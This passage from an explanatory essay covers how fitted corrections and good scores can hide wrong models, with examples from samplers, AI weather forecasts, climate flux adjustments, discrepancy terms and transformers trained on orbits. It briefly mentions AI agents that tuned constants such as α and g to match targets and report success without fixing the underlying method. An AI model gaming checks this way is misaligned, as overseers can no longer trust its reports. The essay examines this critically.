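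1. Draw a value for the parameter from the prior, and treat it as the truth.
2. Use the model to simulate a data set from that value.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data and keep, say, 99 roughly independent draws.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws are smaller than the true value. This count, from 0 to 99, is the true value's rank.
5. Repeat hundreds of times with new true values, and plot the ranks.

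If the sampler is correct, every rank is equally likely. The true value came from the prior and the data came from the true value, so given the data, the true value is a random draw from the posterior. The sampler's 99 draws should come from the same posterior. That makes 100 draws from one distribution, and the true value is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places in sorted order.

The shape of the plot helps identify the fault. If the draws are systematically too high, the true values tend to rank low and the plot tilts. If the draws are bunched too tightly, the true values too often fall below or above nearly all of them, and the plot is high at both ends.

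A test that compares only posterior means can pass a sampler that gets the spread wrong. Suppose a parameter has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data consist of one measurement y with normal error of standard deviation 1. The correct posterior has mean y/2 and standard deviation 0.707. A faulty sampler gets the mean right but halves the standard deviation to 0.354. Comparing means will never reveal the fault, however many data sets are used. Checking where the true value falls among the sampler's draws will reveal it, because the true value should be in the lowest or highest 5% of the draws 10% of the time, but with this sampler it is there 41% of the time.

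The rank plot for the covariance parameter in bayesm-rs was tilted, and it became flat after the team repaired the path calculation. The team then ran the procedure on every corrected sampler, with 500 to 1,000 repetitions per model, and the ranks were consistent with a flat plot.

Simulation-based calibration can also pass a wrong program, such as a sampler that ignores the data and returns random draws from the prior. The true values come from the prior too, so the ranks are uniform. Comparing the sampler's means with those from the old package would expose the error almost immediately, which is a good reason to run both tests. Neither test can show that the model describes real consumers, since calibration simulates its data from the model itself.

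### A correlation of 0.991

The other extension reimplemented HART, a method that predicts each consumer's preferences from characteristics such as age and income. It adds up many small decision trees and shrinks their effects towards zero to prevent overfitting. The original estimates the scale of each coefficient as it runs and adapts the shrinkage to that scale. The agents replaced this rule with one fixed constant for all coefficients.

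On a survey of 946 bank customers, with 14 coefficients for each, the two versions' predictions had a correlation of 0.991. The rewrite also reproduced most of a difference between two groups of customers that the original was good at finding. The difference was 2.10 in the original, 1.91 in the rewrite and 0.11 in a simpler linear model. But for 11 of the 14 coefficients, the rewrite's average prediction was more than 0.25 standard deviations away from the original's, and the coefficient of most interest was off by 1.20.

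These results are compatible because correlation ignores some kinds of error. Multiplying every prediction by 0.8 and adding 5, for example, would give new predictions whose correlation with the originals was still exactly 1. The figure of 0.991 also pooled all 14 coefficients, so large differences between coefficients could produce a high correlation even if the predictions within each one were poor. A suite that accepted any correlation above 0.99 would have passed the rewrite, but the team tested each coefficient separately, and the rewrite failed.

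The team then varied the constant. They measured the share of the variation between customers that the model explained for the coefficient of most interest:

| Version | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Rewrite, tighter constant | 0.063 |
| Rewrite, default constant | 0.152 |
| Original HART | 0.214 |
| Rewrite, looser constant | 0.272 |

A constant somewhere between the default and the looser setting would presumably give 0.214. An agent told to match that figure could find the constant with a grid search and report success, as the cosmology agent did with α, but it would not have restored the rule that adapts the shrinkage to each coefficient. No setting the team tried brought all 14 coefficients within the tolerance. After the agents restored the adaptive rule, changing the old constant did not affect the result.

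Li and colleagues report that the basic rewrite went better than the extensions because the agents could compare every function with the original package. The extensions depended on choices that the reference outputs didn't determine.

### Equally accurate networks

Fitted models have the same problem on a larger scale, because a neural network has so many adjustable numbers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that are about equally accurate on held-out data. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has infinitely many solutions.

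Take a model with two inputs and two weights:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the correct weights are 1 and 0, but x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the data. The predictions then depend only on the sum of the weights, so the pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) fit the training data and any held-out sample of the same data equally well. Here h is x₁ − x₂, which is zero in every example. When the inputs differ, with x₁ equal to 1 and x₂ equal to 0, the three models predict 1, 0 and 5.

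Breiman had already found that equally accurate models can disagree about which variables matter. D'Amour and colleagues showed that they can also behave differently once conditions change. They tested training procedures of the quality companies were then using for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They ran each procedure several times, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights. The networks had the same accuracy on held-out data but performed differently under stress tests.

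A stress test uses inputs chosen to check a particular behaviour. It might compare a model's accuracy across groups of patients, add noise to photographs, or change one detail of an input and see whether the output changes as it should.

The divergence distinguishes underspecification from a better-known fault, in which the training data favours a model that uses the wrong feature. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which could include information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model for that data had to use them. Retraining the network would probably have produced the same mistake. With underspecification, retraining produces a different model each time, and the data may allow a good model without making the training procedure more likely to select it.

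Retraining a network a few times is therefore a useful check, but only disagreement is informative. If five networks give five different answers in a new situation, at least four are wrong, but networks that all agree may share a fault.

### Storms missing from the training data

AI weather models, for example, learn to forecast from decades of past weather, and they now beat the best physics-based programs on many average scores. But the strongest storms are rare, and the training data contains none stronger than those on record.

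In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the global weather six hours ahead and uses each forecast as input for the next. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

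Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to a storm of Category 3 or above, and the researchers used 970 hPa as the threshold for Category 5, the strongest class. They prepared five training sets and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights. They then used all 25 networks to forecast the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

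| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | 25% of the samples, none with a strong storm | About as good as the full set |
| No strong storms | The 25% of samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| No strong Pacific storms | Such samples in the Western Pacific only | Many Pacific storms reached Category 5 |
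| No strong Atlantic storms | Such samples in the North Atlantic only | Storms intensified, with some reaching Category 5 |

The random set was as small as the set without strong storms, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm stronger than any in the training data, the networks trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken.

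For example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the networks trained on the full data reached Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. These forecasts came from five separately trained networks and 51 slightly different starting conditions, so a forecaster who took their agreement as a sign of reliability would have been badly misled.

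The usual tests did not reveal the problem. The networks trained without strong storms scored about as well as the others on global weather, on tropical weather, on storms of Category 1 and 2, and on the paths of the Category 5 storms.

A global score changes little when a model gets worse at predicting cyclones, because cyclones cover so few grid points. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations. If a model's errors tripled at those points and stayed the same everywhere else, its root-mean-square error, the standard measure, would grow by a factor of √(0.995 + 0.005 × 9) = 1.02, or 2%. Tripling the errors only in Category 5 storms, which are a small part of that 0.5%, would raise it even less.

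The networks whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better, which suggests that they can apply what they learn in one place to another. But the storms have to work in the same way. The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many low pressures from storms at higher latitudes, but these storms draw their energy from a different source, and including them didn't help.

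Sun and colleagues expected newer models to fail similarly, because they learn in much the same way, but had the resources to retrain only FourCastNet. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested newer models without retraining them. They looked for every case in 2018 and 2020 in which a place was hotter, colder or windier than it had been in that calendar month in the training data. For 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighbouring places often break records in the same heatwave, so the number of independent tests is much smaller.

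Most of the AI models beat the leading physics-based program on ordinary days, but when the weather broke records, the physics-based program was more accurate at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the old maximum.

Choosing cases by what happened favours a model that predicts extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast exceeded the record. The physics-based program still performed better. The AI models also tended to go wrong on the same events, so comparing them with one another would have given little warning.

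Forecasts of a storm in Dubai in April 2024 seem to contradict these results. The storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city, where the maximum in the training data was 33. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted over 50 millimetres five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute this to similar storms elsewhere that had brought as much rain or more. They call this "translocation", as opposed to extrapolation from weaker storms.

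To test the idea, they capped rainfall from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres, while its global scores hardly changed.

This is weaker evidence than the hurricane experiment. The earlier study removed strong storms, but this one kept them and gave them false rainfall figures. Even a model that had learned a general rule connecting moisture and wind to rain would have unlearned it, because the altered data contradicted it. The result shows that GraphCast's Dubai forecast depended on data from elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out extrapolation. The AI models also did poorly on Zhang's records, most of which were unprecedented only for a particular place and month, so translocation evidently has limits.

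Whether newer models have overcome the weakness depends partly on what people measure. Chalumeau and colleagues tested models that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. One of them, FGN, predicted cyclone positions in 2025 better than the leading physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms. But FGN still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which the physics-based system predicted more accurately. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that Pangu-Weather, an AI model, predicts typhoon paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few typhoons that turn suddenly.

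The weak winds may come partly from the oracle, ERA5, which itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. A model that reproduced it perfectly would still be wrong about real storms. WeatherNext Cyclones, the AI model introduced in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, also learned from a database of historical cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event. This is good evidence that AI models can forecast a cyclone's strength well. It doesn't show that they can forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data. Testing that would require withholding the strongest storms from the new model's training data too.

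## Correction terms learned on purpose

Physics-based models also have gaps, which scientists often fill with fitted corrections that nobody claims to understand. A weather model based on the laws of motion can't follow every gust and droplet, so it uses formulas in their place. An engineer whose simulated bridge always bends slightly too little may add a statistical correction instead of waiting for a better theory. These corrections can be legitimate, but they affect how far anyone can trust the model's other numbers.

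### Writing the error into the model

The standard method comes from the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). Scientists typically calibrated a model by ad hoc fitting and then made predictions with the fitted values. Kennedy and O'Hagan instead gave the model's own error a place in the equation:

observation = simulator(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

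Here x stands for the conditions the experimenter controls, such as the length of a pendulum, and θ stands for the unknown parameters, such as g. Noise is measurement error, which changes each time somebody repeats the experiment. The discrepancy is the part of the mismatch that recurs under the same conditions.

Since nobody has a formula for the discrepancy, Kennedy and O'Hagan describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The modeller chooses how far the curves typically stray from zero and how sharply they bend. Each observation makes curves that pass far from it less likely, so the plausible curves form a narrow band near the data and a wider one elsewhere. Predictions include the uncertainty about both θ and the discrepancy.

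*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors that remain after calibration form a smooth pattern instead of random scatter. This is sensible advice, but calibration can remove the pattern. After the agent set g to 9.22, the model had almost no error left on the twenty pendulums at 40 degrees, so this check would have given no reason to add a discrepancy term.

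### Why a good fit can't separate the two

Take any value of θ, right or wrong, and define the discrepancy as:

discrepancy(x) = reality(x) − simulator(x, θ)

The simulator and the discrepancy now add up to reality exactly. For the pendulums, g could be 9.81 with a discrepancy of 3%, or 9.22 with no discrepancy. O'Hagan (2015) points out in the slides *Inverting an Imperfect Model* that even unlimited observations would reveal only this sum, within the range of the data, so θ could still in principle be anything. Statisticians call such a parameter unidentifiable.

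A good fit from the corrected model is no evidence for the simulator. If the simulator returned zero for every input, the corrected model would fit just as well, because the discrepancy term would fit the data by itself.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the problem with an example small enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort x into work y. In theory y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, and its true value is 0.65. Friction wastes some of the effort, so the real machine follows:

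y = 0.65x ÷ (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 4, the theory gives 2.6 units of work and the machine delivers 2.17. The analyst has noisy measurements of x and y and wants to know β, but doesn't know the formula for friction.

Suppose the analyst ignores friction and fits a straight line through the origin. O'Hagan gives the results for efforts between 0.1 and 4. The last column is the error divided by the stated uncertainty.

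| Observations | Estimate of β | Stated uncertainty | Error ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | – |

More data make the analyst more certain of a wrong estimate, and that estimate depends on which efforts were measured. With unlimited observations, efforts between 0.1 and 2 give an estimate of 0.605, and efforts between 2 and 6 give 0.529. The machine's efficiency shouldn't depend on that choice, so the shift is a sign that β has absorbed something else. But a line fits each range fairly well, and O'Hagan notes that it takes a lot of data to see any curve in this machine's output.

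Next, the analyst adds a Gaussian process for the discrepancy. The stated uncertainty becomes much wider and no longer shrinks towards a wrong value. This is an improvement, but the range still misses the true value of 0.65. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) gives the average estimates from the 2014 study as 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61, both further from the true value than the straight line's estimate.

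The next table compares the true β with a wrong one and shows the discrepancy that each needs to match the machine exactly.

| Effort | Actual work | Discrepancy if β = 0.65 | Discrepancy if β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | +0.069 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | +0.082 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | −0.033 |

Both columns fit perfectly, but the wrong β mostly needs smaller corrections. The Gaussian process starts from the assumption that the discrepancy is probably close to zero and as likely to be positive as negative, so the column with the wrong β looks more plausible. But real friction always reduces the work, and by more as the effort grows.

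Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan restricted the Gaussian process to curves that are zero and flat at zero effort and slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. An analyst may know this much about friction without knowing its formula. With these restrictions, the average estimates rose to 0.641 and 0.638. The data hadn't changed, so the improvement came entirely from knowledge about the shape of the discrepancy.

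Li and Xiong object that conditions on slopes are hard to obtain. They propose a weaker requirement, that the analyst state the average discrepancy over some range. Assuming an average of zero gives an estimate of 0.574 over all efforts from 0.2 to 4, and 0.629 over efforts only up to 1, where friction matters less. Using the correct average for the whole range gives 0.650, but nobody could know that average without already knowing β.

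Li and Xiong find the same with a simulated falling ball, where the true g is exactly 10 and the fitted model leaves out air resistance. The best fit over one second gives a g of 7.41. Assuming instead that the model is right on average for the first half second, before the ball has picked up much speed, gives 8.94. This assumption is also false, since air slows the ball from the start, but it is closer to the truth than assuming no air resistance.

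### Accurate predictions from wrong parameters

Some parameters have no true value to recover. Li and Xiong follow the 2014 study in separating physical parameters, which mean something in the science behind the model, from tuning parameters, whose best value is whatever makes the model fit. Some statisticians avoid the problem by defining the "true" θ as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality. That definition works for a tuning parameter, but in the falling-ball example it would make the "true" value of gravity 7.41.

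The discrepancy term works if the purpose is only to predict within the range of the data. For the simple machine, O'Hagan reports that predictions at an effort of 1.5 are correct and improve with more data. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) likewise describes the method as unstable for calibration but more robust for prediction. But the estimated parameters depend on the type of curve the modeller chose for the discrepancy, according to *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021). Two analysts with the same data and simulator could therefore report different efficiencies for one machine.

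Another of O'Hagan's examples is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools with it. A slightly wrong model, fitted to 91 measurements without a discrepancy term, gives a peak temperature of 11.85, only 3% below the true peak of 12.17. The same fit gives an initial heating rate of 12.77 when the true rate is 10, an error that checking only the peak would not reveal.

Predicting beyond the data is harder, and the correct parameter can make the prediction less accurate. At an effort of 6, the simple machine delivers 3.0 units of work. The straight line predicts 3.39 with the wrong β of 0.565, but 3.9 with the true β of 0.65. The wrong value does better because it already accounts for some of the friction. Far from the data, a Gaussian process correction centred on zero returns to zero, leaving only the simulator's prediction. So the analyst needs both the right β and some knowledge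 of how friction behaves at unmeasured efforts.

Medical models face the same trade-off. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) fits a simple model of blood flow to data simulated from a fuller one, for several individuals. Without a discrepancy term, the fit underestimated both of the model's physical parameters. With one, the estimated ranges included everyone's true values, though some ranges were very wide. Assuming that the model fails in the same way for each person reduced the uncertainty by 34% for one parameter and 47% for the other. The discrepancies were similar enough to justify this assumption, which the researchers could verify because they had simulated the patients.

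### Flux adjustments in early climate models

Climate modellers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when they began to join models of the atmosphere to models of the ocean. Each model worked fairly well alone, but once joined they exchanged slightly wrong amounts of heat and fresh water, and the simulated climate drifted away from the real one over the decades. Many groups responded by adding or removing a set amount of heat and water at each point on the sea surface, a correction called flux adjustment. They chose the amounts that kept the present climate steady, and used the same amounts when they raised the carbon dioxide in the model.

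The modellers did this openly, but in places the adjustments reached tens of watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide changes the planet's energy balance by only about four watts per square metre. In 1994 *Science* ran a news article headlined "Climate Modeling's Fudge Factor Comes Under Fire".

Defenders replied that the same adjustment was present with and without the extra carbon dioxide, so it would cancel when they subtracted one run from the other. A toy planet shows what is right about this and what isn't. Suppose its temperature in degrees Celsius settles at:

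T = (G + A) ÷ λ

G is the heating, A is the adjustment, and λ measures how strongly the planet sheds extra heat as it warms. If G is 18 and the true λ is 1.2, the planet settles at 15 degrees without any adjustment. A faulty model with a λ of 0.8 settles at 22.5 degrees. Its builders notice the error and set A to −6, which brings the model to 15 degrees.

Doubling carbon dioxide adds roughly 3.7 watts per square metre. This warms the planet by 3.7 ÷ 1.2 = 3.1 degrees and the model by 3.7 ÷ 0.8 = 4.6 degrees. A appears in neither calculation, so the defenders were right that it cancels. But the fault in λ doesn't cancel, and the adjustment removed the 7.5-degree error that would have drawn attention to it. Any λ can reproduce the present climate if the modeller can choose A freely, just as any β can fit the simple machine with a suitable discrepancy.

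Better models of the ocean and atmosphere eventually made the adjustments unnecessary. The British model HadCM3 ran stably without them around 2000, and most models in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report had dropped them.

### A learned convection scheme in a warmer climate

Climate models still need approximations for processes smaller than their grid cells, which are often around 100 kilometres wide. A thundercloud is much narrower, but it carries heat and moisture upwards and produces rain. Modellers represent its effect with a parameterization, a formula that uses a cell's average temperature and humidity to estimate what the clouds in it do. Machine learning can fit such a formula to detailed simulations of clouds.

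O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, tested whether a learned formula still works when the climate changes. They trained it to imitate a conventional parameterization, so they could calculate the correct answer for any climate, real or hypothetical. The simulated planet was covered by water and had no seasons. They used a random forest and trained it on 700,000 columns of air from a climate with an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C).

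On held-out columns from the same climate, the forest accounted for 82% of the variation in how clouds heated and dried the air, and 95% of the variation in rainfall. Running it inside the climate model was a harder test, because its errors could push the air into states absent from its training data. The model ran stably and reproduced the average climate and the extremes of rainfall.

They then warmed the planet by about 6.5 degrees. Using the random forest trained on the cooler climate, the model predicted changes in tropical rain that were wrong and far too large. Within about 25 degrees of the equator, the forest had no skill at predicting how clouds heated the air. The training data contained no conditions as hot as the new tropics and no clouds as high.

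The forest's design contributed to both results. It predicts by averaging training examples, so it can't produce negative rain or create energy, which probably helped keep the model stable. Averaging also prevents it from predicting stronger heating than the strongest in its training data.

A random forest trained only on the warm climate worked in both the warm and the cool climate. O'Gorman and Dwyer traced this to the regions outside the tropics, which in the warm climate resemble the tropics of the cool one. When they trained a forest on those regions alone, it failed in the tropics of the warm climate but predicted the tropics of the cool climate well. AI weather models seem to have forecast the Dubai storm in a similar way, by learning from storms elsewhere.

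Training on both climates also worked, but the warm examples have to come from detailed simulations because nobody can measure the clouds of a future climate. The learned formula will inherit the simulations' errors.

### Inputs that change less, and hybrid models

Another remedy is to give the formula relative humidity as an input instead of grams of water vapour. Near the sea surface, air at 80% relative humidity contains about 18 grams of water vapour per kilogram at 27°C and about 22 at 31°C. The data used to learn the formula may include no examples at 22 grams but many at 80%.

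Tom Beucler and colleagues tried this in *Climate-invariant machine learning* (2024). They replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, and temperature with an estimate of how buoyant a rising parcel of air would be. Neural networks trained in a cold simulated climate then made much better predictions in a warm one.

The choice of inputs assumes that clouds respond to relative humidity and buoyancy in the same way in both climates, which data from one climate can't confirm. As with friction in the simple machine, the improvement comes from what the modeller already knew about the physics, and it is only as reliable as that knowledge.

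Hybrid models combine physical equations with learned parts. Google reported in 2024 that its hybrid model NeuralGCM responded plausibly when the sea was made one or two degrees warmer, but not four. *Beyond the Training Data* (Helge Heuer and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for convection that also predicts its own error. Where the predicted error is large, the climate model relies more on a conventional formula. Several versions simulated rainfall better than the conventional formula alone, and the model ran stably for at least 20 simulated years.

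This is a good way to avoid applying a learned term where it is unreliable. But the network learned to predict its error from the same training data, so its error estimates could also fail in a climate unlike any in that data. A separate check on whether the inputs lie within the range of the training data would not depend on those estimates.

### A turbulence equation that gained a derivation

A learned correction can sometimes be explained. In turbulence modelling, the equivalent of a parameterization is a closure, a formula for the effect of eddies too small for the grid. Suppose a grid cell contains two streams of air, moving at 1 and 3 metres per second. The model stores only their average, 2, whose square is 4. But the equations of motion depend on the average of the squares, which is (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5. The closure has to estimate the missing 1 from the averages stored on the grid.

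The University of Chicago's *Scientists pair AI and human knowledge to tackle notoriously difficult physics question* describes how Karan Jakhar, Yifei Guan and Pedram Hassanzadeh looked for a closure with equation discovery, in which an algorithm searches for an equation that reproduces the data. The first equation was close but not accurate enough. The researchers worked out that it didn't account properly for the energy that passes between small and large eddies, and told the algorithm to include this. The new equation gave accurate simulations, including of extreme events, with much less computation.

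They then derived the same equation by hand from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its slope, its curvature and so on (*Physical Review Letters*, 2026). Earlier work had stopped after the first terms, and simulations that used only those terms became unstable.

The simplest case shows how a derivation can account for a fitted number. If the speed changes steadily across a cell of width Δ, with slope s, the missing part is:

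s²Δ² ÷ 12

The 12 comes from averaging the square of the distance from the cell's centre. An algorithm that fitted the coefficient to data without this derivation would return about 0.083. A reviewer who asked where 0.083 came from could learn that it is 1/12 and under what condition that holds, but there was no such explanation for α = 0.27.

Hassanzadeh says that the discovery guided the mathematics, so the researchers knew what their derivation had to produce, as John Herapath did when he slipped a √2 into his to get the speed of sound he wanted. But anyone can check a Taylor expansion line by line, and its terms don't depend on the data used in the search. The university's press release says that tests in simulations of ocean currents are still under way, so it's too early to say how widely the closure works.

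### When a learned correction is sound

Most learned corrections are never derived from theory, but they can still be useful if people treat them as fits to particular conditions. The pendulum constant 1.031 would be acceptable if a note gave the angles at which it works and the program refused to run, or at least warned the user, outside that range. A note alone wouldn't have been enough for the flux adjustments. Everybody knew about them, and modellers still fitted them to the present climate and used them to study a different one.

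The final result must include the uncertainty of the correction. If a prediction depends on a discrepancy that might be anywhere between −0.1 and −0.4, reporting only the measurement error makes the prediction look far more precise than it is. O'Hagan warns that even the wide ranges from a Gaussian process may be too narrow outside the data, because they reflect the modeller's assumptions about how the curve behaves where nobody has observed it. Repeating the calculation with other plausible assumptions helps show how much the answer depends on them.

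A parameter fitted alongside a learned correction should be treated as a physical quantity only if something other than the fit supports it, such as a separate measurement or knowledge of the discrepancy's shape. The value 7.41 is a reasonable setting for predicting that ball's height during that second, but a programmer who took it for gravity and used it in the pendulum formula would get periods 16% too long.

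## Whether models that predict well have learned the law

The falling-ball model at least had a parameter for gravity, but a neural network trained to predict the positions of planets has none. If its predictions are accurate, it may have learned Newton's law of gravitation or some other way to predict the rest of an orbit.

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which made it possible to predict their positions very accurately. But his ellipses didn't explain why planets move that way, and they didn't help with other problems. Newton's laws imply the ellipses and also apply to tides and cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict planets' positions had also learned Newton's laws.

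### A transformer trained on orbits

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict each position from the earlier ones.

The model's R² on held-out solar systems was above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect match. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was still about 1,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

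In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that happens next. Physicists call this set of quantities the state. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, then further training on a new quantity that depends on the state should lead it to predictions that also depend on the state. They call their test an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate in one way when the data allow many. The probe works like this:

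1. Choose a rule that turns the state into a single number, such as a weighted sum of its parts.
2. Take 100 simulated sequences and calculate this number at one moment in each.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these 100 examples, which means training it further on the new task.
4. Use the copy to predict the number for a fixed set of new inputs.
5. Repeat this with 100 such data sets, starting from the original transformer each time.
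6. Fit a simple model that receives the state directly, and use it for comparison. Where it gives two inputs similar numbers, the transformer should too.

The last step checks whether the transformer makes similar predictions for orbits in similar states. It doesn't score accuracy, because 100 examples are compatible with many rules. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

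In a smaller experiment, a walker starts at the first of five places in a row and can move right, move left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at the second place. The researchers gave each place a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on 100 labelled sequences. A network that keeps track of the walker's place should give both sequences the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same place alike and 0.68 for telling different places apart. Yet its top prediction for the walker's next move was always legal.

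The researchers also trained networks on the board game Othello, where the transformer's top choice was legal 99.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors but had the same legal next moves as the true board. Training had scored only the next move, so it did not penalize a network at that step for confusing two boards with the same legal moves.

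The Othello results are also a reason for caution about the probe. The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. But after both were fine-tuned to identify which colour had more pieces, the one trained on Othello was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Training on the game had evidently given the transformer something useful about the board that neither score measured. Across the different kinds of trained network, though, those with better probe scores tended to perform better on new tasks.

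### Five formulas for gravity

The best-known result concerns the force itself, which Newton's law gives as:

F = G × m₁m₂ ÷ r²

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the forces in about 9,000 simulated orbits and had it predict the forces in 1,000 others. A pebble would follow nearly the same orbit as a planet, so almost nothing about a planet's mass can be inferred from its orbit. They therefore also supplied two known forces from each of the 1,000 test orbits. With those, the other forces in the orbit can be calculated from distance alone. If the force is 8 at a distance of 1, it must be 2 at a distance of 2. The researchers also chose test moments whose states closely resembled those in the training data.

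They then used symbolic regression to look for a short formula that described the predictions, combining variables and numbers through addition, multiplication, sine and a few other operations. They ran it on five samples, which they call galaxies, of 1,000 predictions each.

| Sample | Formula found, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
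| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three omit the distance. The same search returned m₁m₂/r² all five times when the researchers ran it on a comparison model that received the true state, so the search could find the law.

Vafa and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the five samples were random draws from the same test set. If the predictions follow no short formula, the search will fit accidents of each sample and return a different formula every time. The table therefore shows that the predictions don't obey Newton's law without establishing that the network contains five other laws.

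The comparison model also contains no law. It is a lookup procedure that finds the two training examples with the most similar masses, positions and velocities, and averages their forces. The test recovers Newton's law because the stored forces obey it. A model can therefore pass this test without containing any law, as long as it recognises similar states. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the lookup received the masses directly, while the transformer had to connect each test orbit with the two forces it had been given.

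In an easier version, each system had only two bodies, with comparable masses. The resulting formula, m₁/e^r, was simpler but still wrong.

### Changing the network's inputs and memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa's transformer read each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins. It represented each bin by a list of numbers that started out random, so it had to learn from examples that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501.

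Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to check how well it had done so. A linear probe finds the weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that best reproduces some quantity. The best weighted sums for the coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from coordinates this distorted.

The bins also hide the force more directly. They cover 100 astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun is one), so each is 0.014 units wide. For a planet 20 units from a star like the Sun, gravity changes the planet's weekly movement by only about 0.00004 units from one week to the next, or 1/400 of a bin. A few successive positions can't reveal a change that small, so the network has to use a long stretch of the orbit. This favours learning the shape of the path over learning the force.

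Liu and colleagues tested three changes on simpler simulations with one planet per star. They replaced the bins with ordinary numbers, which give the network the positions directly. This change alone made long predictions unstable, because each small error became part of the next input, and simulated planets fell into their stars or flew away. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the inputs during training, so that the network learned to correct small errors. With the best amount of noise, the network predicted better than the best version with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

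But this network had learned to predict orbits as Kepler did, from the shape of the ellipse. Linear probes recovered the ellipse's size, shape and orientation with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The network could look back over 100 positions, so it could fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve.

The last change was to let the network see only the two latest positions. The R² for the force rose to about 0.999, while the figure for the ellipse fell to around 0.9. Newton's equations show why. Over a short time step Δt:

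next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The network already has the current and previous positions, so it only has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

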